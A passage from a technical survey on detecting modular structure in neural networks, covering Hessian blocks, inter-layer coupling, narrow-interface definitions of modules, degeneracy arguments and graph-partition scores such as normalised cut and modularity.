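where v_ci is the weight from hidden neuron i to output c, and the sums cover all C outputs. The weights in a new network are random, so the terms in the numerator are as often negative as positive and largely cancel. The terms in the denominator are all positive and add up. The ratio therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√C as the number of outputs grows.

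With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the weights into different outputs do interact, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A new network gives every class a probability of about 1/C, and the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks is then roughly

(1/C²) / [(1/C)(1 − 1/C)] = 1/(C − 1)

This is 1 for two classes, 0.11 for ten and less than 0.00001 for a language model that chooses among 128,000 tokens.

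Collobert had earlier, in 2004, attributed the Hessian's block structure to cross-entropy itself. As a classifier becomes confident, the factor p(1 − p) in its Hessian approaches zero, where p is the probability of the correct class. Dong and colleagues point out that this factor also multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it can't explain why they differ from the rest. Collobert saw no blocks with squared error, probably because the task had only two classes.

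Training does change the Hessian. With cross-entropy, the entries linking hidden-layer weights to output-layer weights had a striped pattern before training, which faded as training went on. Even this is not clear evidence that modules are forming, since Dong and colleagues think the formula for the Hessian can account for it directly. Their proofs are narrower than their experiments, covering only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, with random weights and random data. The proofs show that having many outputs is enough to produce the blocks, but they don't rule out other causes.

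Anyone looking for learned modules in a weight Hessian should therefore compare it with the Hessian of an untrained network of the same design, and look for blocks that contain more than one neuron. Entries away from the diagonal may be more informative. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) approximates the Hessian of OPT-125M, a small language model. The result has repeated blocks along the diagonal, but also correlations between layers in different transformer blocks.

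In the same paper, the researchers also reduced the numerical precision of two layers at a time. Some of the largest increases in perplexity came from pairs that included an attention layer's value matrix, or that combined the two matrices of a feedforward layer. A pair's increase is evidence of interaction only if it exceeds the sum of the increases from changing each layer alone.

### Coupling between layers

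Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, extend the activation Hessian to whole layers. For layers V and W, their Hessian block has two parts:

H_VW = J_Vᵀ (∇²L) J_W + R

J_V and J_W are the Jacobians of the network's outputs with respect to the two layers, and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part, called the Gauss-Newton part, arises when both layers influence outputs that affect the loss. The residual R is the sum of the outputs' second derivatives, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The split is useful for separating these two kinds of interaction. It is not new, and the corrected version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim to a new general theory.

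Compare two ways of combining b and c, with the loss ½(y − t)²:

- **Addition, y = b + c:** the Gauss-Newton part is 1 and the residual is 0.
- **Multiplication, y = b·c:** the Gauss-Newton part is b·c and the residual is y − t.

Multiplication lets c control how strongly b affects the output, which is closer to what Lipson had in mind than addition, where the neurons merely share an output. Only multiplication produces a residual, but the residual is proportional to the error, so it is zero when the network's answer is correct, even though c still controls b's effect. One could avoid this by taking second derivatives of the output instead of the loss.

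The split also helps to explain a result from Lange and colleagues. In a network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums, the residual is zero except at the points where a ReLU switches on or off. They used such networks, so their activation Hessian differed from output sensitivity only in how it weighted the outputs. The two measures were therefore bound to agree to some extent, whether or not the networks were trained.

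Bolshim and Kugaevskikh measured the size of the residual relative to the Gauss-Newton part in several small networks. In ReLU networks without LayerNorm, this ratio was below 0.0000001, as the theory predicts. In trained networks with LayerNorm, the ratio was about 0.2 with ReLU and 0.5 with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

The figure was far larger for attention. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys to determine where it attends, so the effect of a query depends on the keys. In a toy attention layer trained on artificial data, the residual between queries and keys was on average 69 times the Gauss-Newton part. A measure based on output sensitivity would have missed nearly all of this coupling. The figure may be lower in a more accurate model, because this one made large errors, which tend to increase the residual.

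Two branches of a network that send nothing to each other can still be coupled if they meet later. In one experiment, two branches joined in a layer with a smooth nonlinear function. Before training, the residual between the ends of the branches was 1.33 times the Gauss-Newton part. After training it was 0.08 times that part, so almost all the measured coupling was then of the kind that addition produces.

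Architecture affects these measurements too. In untrained networks with 12 layers and no skip connections, normalised coupling fell steadily from 1 to 0.24 as the distance between layers grew. A clustering algorithm would tend to group neighbouring layers in such a network even before training. Networks with skip connections kept more of their long-range coupling, but they also lacked LayerNorm, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible.

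The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, but multiplying it by a chosen vector doesn't require computing them all, and takes only a small multiple of the time of an ordinary forward and backward pass. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used such products, with random vectors, to estimate the coupling between layers in an image classifier with 11 million weights.

### What derivatives miss

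A derivative measures the effect of a very small change at one point, which may poorly predict the effect of a large change. Suppose an output is tanh(10b). At b = 1 the function is almost flat, and its derivative is less than 0.0000001. Yet setting b to 0 lowers the output from almost 1 to 0. Judged by its derivative, a saturated unit appears not to respond to its input, although that input determines its value.

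Second derivatives can also miss interactions in ReLU networks. Consider a neuron that computes max(0, 2b + 2c − 3), where b and c are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so b and c interact: changing b affects the output only if c is 1. But the function consists of two linear pieces joined at a bend, and none of the four input combinations lies on the bend, so the second derivative is zero at all of them.

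The opposite error is also possible, because downstream measures can give strong connections to a neuron that never fires. The derivative of an output with respect to the neuron's activation depends on its outgoing weights, and it describes what would happen if the activation changed, whether or not it ever does. Connection weights have the same fault, which is one reason researchers moved away from them.

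One response is to measure interaction at more than a single point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Hessians, a method from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee that adds up second derivatives along paths from a baseline input to the actual input. The scores for all pairs of features then sum to the total change in the output. The method needs second derivatives all along the path, but a ReLU has none at its bend. Replacing each ReLU with softplus spreads the bend over a range of values, so the method can measure it.

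Another response is to give up derivatives and compare four runs of the network:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For the ReLU neuron above, this equals 1, the correct answer. But it brings back the heavy computation that interventions require, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads.

### Grouping the parts of language models

Recent methods for language models mostly use first derivatives, which are practical at that scale. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by combining upstream and downstream similarity. They described each neuron, on each prompt, with two lists:

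- **Input attribution:** for each word or piece of a word in the prompt, its value multiplied by the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to it.
- **Output contribution:** for each likely next token, the neuron's activation multiplied by the derivative of that token's score with respect to the activation.

For each pair of neurons, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two input lists and of the two output lists, and replaced negative values with zero. They then took the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both similarities are high. For example, the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions score zero, so neurons in the same cluster are unlikely to cancel each other out.

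They tested this on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. With 64 clusters, essentially no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. When they instead joined the two lists and applied k-means, a standard algorithm, 10.3% of pairs did, and the clusters were far more uneven in size. However, their own method's clusters were not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other one, was only 0.19. They also had to choose the number of clusters themselves. Some clusters were still useful, including ones responsible for a jailbreak that makes the model give harmful medical advice.

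Multiplying by the activation sets the contribution of silent neurons to zero, but constant neurons can still receive large contributions even though they carry no information.

ADAG also relies on simplified gradients. It treats each nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier for a given prompt, and it blocks gradients that pass through queries and keys. This makes the contributions easier to interpret, but the method can't detect when a neuron matters because it changes where the model attends. Coupling of this kind was large in Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's toy attention layer.

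Weights can also be grouped by gradient. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) takes the difference between a network's output on one input and a reference output, and computes its gradient with respect to all the weights. It then looks for directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. Each direction represents a subnetwork that matters a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others. The method splits the effects of changing the weights, unlike the methods that split the weights themselves. It needs inputs that use different parts of the network, because two mechanisms that always operate together would be hard to tell apart from their gradients.

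## Defining a module by its narrow interface

The measures so far score interactions between units, and someone then has to assemble modules from the scores. Another approach starts from the boundary. It defines a module as a set of units that is independent of the rest of the network once we know the values of a few interface variables. If M is the inside of the module, R the rest of the network and S the interface, there are two conditions:

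- **Independence:** I(M;R|S) ≤ δ, where δ is zero in the exact version and a small number of bits in the approximate one.
- **Narrowness:** S is small compared with both M and R.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. Any group of units becomes independent of the rest if S includes the whole group, and S is narrow if it is any single variable.

Calculating the first condition from ordinary runs has the usual problem with shared inputs. In the two-track network with w = 0, the definition requires an interface even though nothing passes between the tracks. Putting b into S reduces the shared information to zero both here and when w = 0.1, so the test can't distinguish separate tracks from linked ones.

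An interventional version avoids this. We hold the interface variables fixed, change anything else inside the module, and check whether the rest of the network responds. With w = 0, the second track never responds to changes in the first, so the interface is empty. With w = 0.1, y2 responds to x1 unless we hold b fixed, so b is the interface. If we ignore changes of up to 0.1 in y2, the interface is empty again.

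### Where the definition comes from

The idea long predates its use on neural networks. In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon illustrated what he called nearly decomposable systems with a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside. Good but imperfect walls divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to disappear. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change. Each room then affects the others through a single number, its temperature, however many cubicles it has.

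Ten years later, the software engineer David Parnas applied a similar idea to programs. He argued that each module should hide a design decision that might change, such as how it stores its data, behind an interface that reveals as little of that decision as possible. Programmers can then rewrite the inside of one module without changing the others. The argument about degeneracy below builds on this freedom to change the inside.

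The probabilistic version is the Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make everything inside the blanket statistically independent of everything outside it. The narrow-interface definition also limits the blanket's size.

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed that such limits are common in the physical world. He hypothesised that the world contains subsystems for which a fairly low-dimensional summary holds all the information relevant far away, and that people recognise these subsystems as objects and categories. For instance, predicting how a gear will affect a distant part of a machine requires knowing the gear's rotation, but not the vibration of each piece of metal.

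Wentworth has supported this with the Telephone Theorem. When information passes through a long series of Markov blankets, each step can lose information about the start but cannot add any, so in the limit whatever remains must pass on perfectly. But *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* points out that the theorem does not limit how much information remains. It holds even for a chain that preserves everything. Neural networks also have a limited number of layers, so a result about infinitely long chains applies to them only loosely.

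Whether the summary is low-dimensional is therefore an empirical question, and Wentworth has also presented it as one. *Computing Natural Abstractions* gives some evidence from a linear model, in which three variables were probably enough to summarise everything about one neighbourhood that was relevant to either of two others. Two of the three were nearly the same for both, with correlations of about 0.996. A reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected in a comment that independence alone gives no reason to prefer a small summary, since 100 nearly redundant variables would satisfy it as well as one.

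Redundancy can help us choose the summary. *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?* starts from information that appears in many places. We can measure the gear's rotation from any part of it, and once we know the rotation, the vibrations of distant parts are independent. Wentworth's later work with David Lorell uses both properties to define a natural latent, a variable that makes the parts independent once we know it and that we can still work out if any one part is missing. The independence requirement rules out a summary that omits something the parts share, and the redundancy requirement rules out one that records details of a single part.

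Natural latents don't always exist. The inputs of the two-track network sometimes differ, so a constant is the only thing we can work out with certainty from either input alone, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make the inputs independent. The tracks therefore have no exact natural latent, even though they share information.

### Three measures of width

There are at least three ways to measure how wide an interface is:

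- **Number of variables:** how many units inside the module connect to units outside it.
- **Rank of the Jacobian:** the number of independent ways in which small changes to the module's units can move the units outside.
- **Bits:** how much information crosses the boundary, measured by intervention.

These measures can give different answers about which of two interfaces is wider. The table compares three cases. In the first, 100 neurons connect to the outside, but the outside depends on them only through two weighted sums, p and q, which are independent and each take four values equally often. In the second, one neuron takes 1,024 values equally often, and each value has a different effect on the outside. In the third, the outside receives only tanh(20b − 10), where b is 0 or 1 equally often.

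| What crosses the boundary | Variables | Jacobian rank | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, through two sums | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| One neuron with 1,024 values | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One neuron, through a steep tanh | 1 | almost 0 | 1 |

The first interface is the widest by the first two measures, but the second is the widest in bits. In the last row, the rank misses a saturated unit, as derivative-based measures generally do, even though b can be recovered exactly from the output.

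The number of variables depends on the choice of units. We could rotate the 100 neurons so that two carried p and q and the other 98 had no outside connections. This would cut the count from 100 to 2 without changing the network's output. The rank and the number of bits would stay the same, but bits are hard to measure for continuous activations.

A link of strength 0.000001 adds as much to the exact rank as a link of strength 1, so in practice one has to ignore effects below some threshold. The rank can also differ between one input and a whole dataset. If a module has 50 ReLU neurons with separate effects outside it, and a different one fires on each input, the rank is 1 on every input but 50 overall. To get a rank for the whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues, in their paper on degeneracy, multiply the Jacobian's transpose by the Jacobian for each input, average the results and count the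 eigenvalues that are not close to zero.

### Why separate modules leave more freedom in the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason to expect narrow interfaces in trained networks. Their argument uses free directions, the independent changes to the weights that degeneracy allows. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation and both feed a third, adding 1 to the first neuron's weight into the third and subtracting 1 from the second's leaves the third neuron's input unchanged. This gives one free direction for every neuron that the pair feeds.

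To count such freedoms, they define a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with altered weights and those of the original:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Here θ* is the original set of weights and the sum covers n inputs. The behavioural loss is zero only if the outputs match on every input. The ordinary training loss would be less suitable, because two networks can make different errors and still have the same average loss.

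They then look at the volume V(ε) of the region of weight space where the behavioural loss is below a cutoff ε. The effective parameter count is

N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d log V(ε) / dε

Suppose each weight can lie between −1 and 1, the cutoff is 0.0001 and the loss is w₁². Then w₁ must be within 0.01 of zero, which leaves 1% of its range. Any other weights can take any value, so the effective parameter count is 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², two weights matter, so the count is 2 and the acceptable region is roughly 100 times smaller.

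Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of degenerate models, predicts that learning favours more degenerate regions of parameter space and that networks found there generalise better. The argument linking degeneracy to modules then has three steps.

**Free directions can interfere with each other.** If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights start at zero, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The points of zero loss form a cross rather than a plane, so the network has one degree of freedom instead of two.

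**Free directions in separate modules do not interfere.** If two modules have separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them, the behavioural loss is the sum of one part that depends only on the first module's weights and another that depends only on the second's. A change that is free in one module stays free however the other module's weights change, so the degrees of freedom add up.

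**Each interface variable can remove some of this freedom.** If the first module sends variables v₁, …, v_m to the second, a change to the first module's weights can preserve its own outputs but alter these variables. Only changes that preserve every vᵢ are guaranteed not to disturb the second module. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a term to the first module's loss that penalizes changes to each vᵢ, which usually leaves fewer free directions.

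In the two-track network with w = 0, we can double the weight from x1 to b and halve the weight from b to y1 without affecting either output. With w = 0.1, the same change alters y2 because it doubles b. If we hold w at 0.1, the link removes a degree of freedom.

### Adding strengths as logarithms

A weak link should remove less freedom than a strong one. If the second module receives vᵢ through a connection of weight wᵢ, changing vᵢ by δ changes the loss by roughly wᵢ²δ². To keep the loss below ε, δ must be smaller than √ε/wᵢ.

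With ε = 0.0001, a link of strength 1 restricts its variable to changes of 0.01, and a link of 0.05 allows changes of 0.2. If their restrictions are independent, two links of 0.05 leave 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the room that there would be without them. This is the same fraction that a single link of 0.25 leaves, since 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

In general, the number of degrees of freedom that a link removes is

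γᵢ = γ̃ (1 − 2 log wᵢ / log ε)

where γ̃ is the number removed by a link of strength 1. The cost is zero if wᵢ is √ε or less. Equivalently, one divides each link's strength by √ε and adds the logarithms. The links of 0.05 are each 5 times √ε, and 5 × 5 = 25, which is the multiple for a link of 0.25.

| Link strength | Multiple of √ε | Cost as a share of γ̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.35 |
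| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

The logarithmic rule penalises many weak links more than a single link of the same total strength, so it favours interfaces with few variables. Adding the strengths would treat two links of 0.05 the same as one of 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, the link of 0.1 in the two-track network gets half the penalty of a full-strength connection.

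Bushnaq and colleagues propose searching for the partition with the smallest sum of these logarithms across its boundaries. They later tried the rule on trained networks as part of the local interaction basis.

The cutoff can change which partition is best. With ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, and one link of 0.5 counts for more than two links of 0.05, because 50 is more than 5 × 5 = 25. With ε = 0.000001, √ε is 0.001, and the two weak links count for more, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is more than 500. With ε = 0.01, the two weak links count for nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of cutoff as an open problem. One of their suggestions is to train several networks from different random starting points and use a cutoff about as large as the variation between them.

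The rule also needs a sensible unit of strength. Raw connection weights are unsuitable because rescaling b by ten, as in the first section, reduces the link from 0.1 to 0.01, and the link then no longer counts at a cutoff of 0.0001.

### How far the argument goes

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that separate modules leave more freedom when all else is equal. A particular network might have a lower effective parameter count without being modular, and some tasks may have no good modular solution. They also expect the restrictions from different interface variables to overlap in practice, so they offer the rule as a first approximation.

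Their most serious reservation is that the argument holds the weights between modules fixed, although training can change them. In the two-track network, halving w after doubling b restores the original y2. If w counts as an adjustable weight, the network has five weights and two degrees of freedom whether w is 0 or 0.1, so separate tracks have no advantage in this example. The advantage may survive in larger networks, where adjusting a few cross-connections can't undo every internal change, but the argument doesn't prove this.

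It is also unclear how much of this freedom is related to modules. Each free or nearly free direction in weight space corresponds to an eigenvalue of the weight Hessian at or near zero, and large networks have very many of these. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) trace most of them to the architecture in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*.

Their explanation starts with a linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then another. Inserting any invertible matrix between the two, along with its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. A network with 20 inputs and 20 hidden neurons therefore has at least 400 directions in which its weights can change without affecting its output. Adding a ReLU preserves only 20 of these exactly, one for rescaling each neuron. To see what happens to the other 380, Kühn and Rosenow gradually increased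 the nonlinearity from none to a full ReLU. Nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues stayed small, growing with the square of the nonlinearity, and their directions stayed close to those of the linear network. Only three joined the large eigenvalues.

They found the same pattern in a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The network had 410,880 weights and reached 53% accuracy. To limit the flatness caused by inputs that hardly vary, they rescaled the data so that 100 directions carried most of the variation. A linear version of the network then had only 900 directions with substantial curvature. The architecture accounted for 383,232 of the rest, and inputs with little variation accounted for the other 26,748. The 5,000 most sharply curved directions of the real network covered 95% of those 900, which implies that almost all of the remaining 400,000 or so were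 nearly free.

This makes it harder to use degeneracy as evidence of modules. In the linear version of that network, the architecture would make about 93% of the weight directions free, so a raw count would probably be similar for a modular and a non-modular network of the same design. A fairer comparison would hold the architecture constant and look at the remaining directions, or at how nearly free the others are. Using the behavioural loss doesn't avoid the problem, because these symmetries leave the network's outputs unchanged, exactly in the linear case and approximately with ReLUs.

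The number of free directions also depends on the nonlinear function. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, at certain settings of the weights, the Hessian of a ReLU network with h hidden neurons has on the order of h² zero eigenvalues, whatever the data. For GELU, the paper's symmetry argument guarantees only on the order of h. Penalties on the weights remove some of the free directions. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a penalty on the squares of the weights in a linear network leaves only rotations free, since other changes between the layers alter the size of the weights.

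A zero eigenvalue does not always indicate a redundant direction either. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* separates directions that are flat because of symmetry from directions along which the network would begin to use a feature it currently ignores. The curvature along a direction of the second kind can pass through zero at a particular strength of the weight penalty. Even without a penalty, a loss of w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, yet any change in w raises the loss. The volume-based count handles this case better than a count of zero eigenvalues because it counts w as half a parameter instead of none.

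### Discovering the interface variables

If narrow interfaces exist, one could try to learn the interface variables directly instead of measuring every pair of units. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) does this for systems in which low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. A causal abstraction is a simpler model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. Researchers usually propose such a model and then test it, which requires a good guess about how the network works.

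Suppose that each of four neurons in one layer affects each of four neurons in the next. An ordinary graph needs 16 arrows. If the effects all pass through one factor Z, then four arrows into Z and four out of it are enough. In general, let A be a table with a 1 wherever one neuron directly affects another. With m factors, A has the form

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

where Q records which neurons feed each factor, R records which neurons each factor feeds, and ◇ means that an entry of A is 1 if at least one factor connects the two neurons. This is low-rank structure, but it concerns which connections exist, whereas the rank of a Jacobian also depends on their strengths.

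Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a valid causal abstraction. This means that if an experiment sets some of the neurons to chosen values, running it on the detailed system and then calculating the factors gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the factor model and running that.

However, different sets of factors might explain the same data. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that sends input only to that factor and at least one that receives input only from it. The arrangement of factors is then unique, apart from their order. The factors' values are still uncertain, because one could double a factor and halve its effects, or apply any other reversible change. Most neurons can belong to several factors, so the method finds interfaces but doesn't assign each neuron to one module.

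#### Results on artificial systems and small networks

They first tested the method on artificial systems with known factors. In 13 settings where at least one of the two stages, into or out of the factors, was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Deliberately mixing up the factors with a random rotation still gave scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so the 0.83 is less impressive than it may seem. The learned factors scored clearly higher than the mixed-up versions in some settings (0.93 compared with 0.69 in one) but only slightly higher in others (0.73 compared with 0.68).

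They then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. A natural method is to check whether the number is even and whether it is divisible by 3. They learned three factors for each network from the activations of 96 hidden neurons and compared the factors with these concepts, using a score that also detects nonlinear relationships. The overall score was 0.72, versus 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11.

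One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. But evenness depends only on the last digit, so a network needs little computation to determine it. The score for divisibility by 3, which depends on all the digits, was 0.32. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the network uses another method.

The proof that the factors are unique assumes that the recorded variables have no hidden common cause. This experiment violates that assumption because all 96 neurons depend on the input digits, which were not among the recorded variables. Saulus and colleagues have to choose the number of factors in advance, and they have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the network's behaviour as predicted. A successful test would be the most direct evidence that the factors are real interfaces.

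Bing, Wahl and Runge took a related approach in 2026 with structural causal bottleneck models, in which one large group of variables affects another through a few intermediate ones. Saulus and colleagues explain that those models start from a known causal graph and use the bottlenecks mainly to estimate effects, while their own method has to learn the graph.

### Wide channels and trivial bottlenecks

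Transformers are a difficult case for the narrow-interface definition because their components pass information through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 coordinates at each position in the text. If we count every variable in the stream, any two groups of components in different layers have an interface of at least 768 variables, however little one affects the other.

Simon encountered a similar problem in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them. The links to consumption would make the economy look like one indivisible system, so Simon treated consumption as a special case.

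One can treat the residual stream the same way, as a medium that modules use rather than as the interface between them. The interface's width is then the number of directions that one module writes to and another reads from. At each position, an attention head in GPT-2 small writes to a subspace of at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, so its direct effect on a later component can't have a rank above 64. The effective number may be much smaller, but one has to measure it, and the result depends on the threshold for ignoring weak effects. It is also difficult to say which module a variable belongs to when a thousand components each write a little in the same direction.

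The opposite problem is that some interfaces are narrow only because of the architecture. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, often sends everything through a small middle layer. If that layer has two neurons, the layers before it affect the layers after it only through two variables, so the two halves pass the test even in an untrained network. The same is true of a yes-or-no classifier, since everything before the final neuron affects the answer through one variable. A single neuron also has only one output variable, although it may have thousands of inputs.

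Comparing each interface with the interface at the same place in untrained networks would reveal these trivial cases, in which the boundary existed from the start and training did not create it. The split could still be useful, because the two halves of an autoencoder do have different jobs.

A group of units can also have a narrow interface without being a single module. If two unrelated modules each send one variable to the rest of the network, the group that contains both has an interface of only two variables. To distinguish one module from several, one has to compare the boundary around the group with the narrowest boundary that divides the group in two.

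## Turning pairwise measurements into a partition

Comparing boundaries requires a score that ranks the possible partitions and a search for the one that scores best. The simplest score is the total interaction that crosses the boundaries between modules, with less being better. A graph of five units is enough to show why it fails:

- Edges of strength 4: 1–2 and 3–4
- Edges of strength 1: 1–3, 2–4 and 1–5

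The strong edges suggest two modules, with unit 5 attached to the first. But a single module containing all five units again gets a perfect score of 0. If we rule that out, splitting off unit 5 gives the lowest score, 1, while separating the two strong pairs gives at least 2. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* describes both failures. Splitting off a single unit is a common failure because one unit has few connections to cut, whereas two groups of 50 units have 2,500 pairs between them.

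### Correcting for size

The normalised cut, which Filan and colleagues used on connection weights, adds up the fraction of each module's edge strength that leads out of the module. A lone unit always adds 1 because all its edges lead out. Isolating unit 5 gives 1/1 + 1/21 = 1.05, while splitting the units into {1,2,5} and {3,4} gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 2/12 + 2/10 = 0.37.

This correction doesn't help if a small group has strong edges inside it and almost none leading out. Filan and colleagues sometimes got scores near zero because a few neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest of the network. They could learn little from such a score about how the other neurons clustered, so they retrained those networks until the score was well above zero.

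The modularity score Q compares the edges inside each module with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [w_c/W − (k_c/2W)²]

Here W is the total edge strength in the graph, w_c is the strength inside module c, and k_c is the sum of its units' edge strengths, which counts internal edges twice. For two modules, Q also equals the edge strength expected between them by chance minus the actual strength between them, all divided by W. Between {1,2,5} and {3,4}, the expected strength is 12 × 10/22 = 5.45 and the actual strength is 2, so Q = 3.45/11 = 0.31. Separating unit 5 from the rest gives an expected strength of 0.95 and an actual strength of 1, so Q is slightly negative.

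| Partition | Strength cut | Normalised cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} / {5} | 1 | 1.05 | −0.004 |
| {1,2,5} / {3,4} | 2 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| {1,2} / {3,4,5} | 3 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| {1,2} / {3,4} / {5} | 3 | 1.47 | 0.27 |

The normalised cut still has its best possible score, 0, when the whole network is one module, so researchers have to choose the number of modules in advance. Modularity, Q, is also 0 for a single module, but higher scores are better and any better-than-chance division scores above 0, so maximising Q can determine the number of modules as well as the division.

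#### Corrections that count units

Other corrections use the number of units in a module instead of the strength of their edges. One is RatioCut, which *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) compares with the normalised cut. It divides the strength leaving each module by the module's number of units and adds the results. The total is 1.25 for isolating unit 5 and 1.67 for {1,2,5} and {3,4}, so RatioCut still isolates unit 5.

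Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, faces the same problem. It looks for a system's weakest link, called the minimum information partition, which is the division that loses the least information. As *Measuring Integrated Information* explains, the entropy of the smaller part limits how much two parts can share, so uneven divisions have an advantage unless we correct for size. Versions of the theory do this differently:

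- *An information integration theory of consciousness* divides the information by the maximum entropy of the smaller part.
- Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, extend this to m parts by dividing by (m − 1) times the smallest part's maximum entropy.
- Version 3.0 of the theory makes no correction.
- *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* divides by the largest value possible for that partition, which equals the number of possible connections it cuts.

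We can apply these rules to the five-unit graph by using edge strengths in place of information and giving each unit a capacity of 1 bit. Under the first two rules, isolating unit 5 ties with separating {1,2,5} from {3,4}, because 1/1 = 2/2. Balduzzi and Tononi break ties in favour of the lower uncorrected value, which isolates unit 5. The version 4.0 rule also isolates unit 5, because doing so cuts a total strength of 1 across 4 pairs of units, or 0.25 per pair, while the other division cuts 2 across 6 pairs, or 0.33 per pair.

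The rules favour even divisions more strongly in larger systems. With 100 units, isolating one separates 99 pairs and halving the system separates 2,500, so under the version 4.0 rule halving can cut 25 times as much interaction and still be chosen. But a rule that counts units doesn't account for the fact that all of unit 5's interaction is with unit 1. If most of a module's interaction should be internal, edge strength is a better measure of its size than the number of units.

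#### Comparing the minimum with the average

A measure proposed for neural networks in 2022 takes the average information exchanged between the two parts of a network, over all two-way partitions, and divides it by the minimum. The ratio is 1 if the amount is the same for every partition, and it grows without limit as the best partition approaches complete separation.

In the five-unit graph, again with edge strengths in place of information, the average over the 15 two-way partitions is 5.87 and the minimum is 1, so the ratio is 5.87. The minimum comes from isolating unit 5. If the edge to unit 5 had a strength of 0.01 and the rest of the graph stayed the same, the ratio would be about 534. Without a weighting, a single nearly silent neuron can therefore make a network look extremely modular. The proposal calls for a weighting to prevent this but does not specify one.

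### Why exact search is rarely possible

Five units have 15 two-way partitions and 52 partitions in total, few enough to check them all. N units have 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 two-way partitions, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴³.

Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that maximising Q is NP-complete. So no algorithm can be both fast and exact on every graph unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum Q, however small.

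Uncorrected scores are much easier to optimise. Fast algorithms exist for finding the minimum two-way cut. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) shows that mutual information between two groups can also be minimised quickly because it is submodular, meaning that adding a unit to a small group raises the score at least as much as adding it to a larger group that contains the small one. Queyranne's algorithm can therefore find the exact minimum with a number of evaluations that grows only as N³.

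Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, tried the algorithm on measures that aren't submodular, including stochastic interaction. In simulated systems of 14 elements, it always found the best division as measured by stochastic interaction. By extrapolation, searching a system of 100 elements would take about 197 seconds, compared with 10²⁵ seconds for checking every division.

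It was slightly less reliable with another measure, which counts only causal influences between the parts. In systems made of two separate halves, it missed the best division in about 3% of trials. In those trials, it split off one element instead of separating the halves, even though the two divisions had similar scores, so a nearly optimal score doesn't guarantee a nearly correct partition.

Correcting for size removes this advantage. Kitazono and colleagues point out that even mutual information is no longer submodular after the correction from IIT 2.0, and balancing the groups also makes the minimum cut hard to find. The scores we can minimise exactly therefore tend to isolate single units.

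### Approximate search

Newman starts from a table with one entry for each pair of units:

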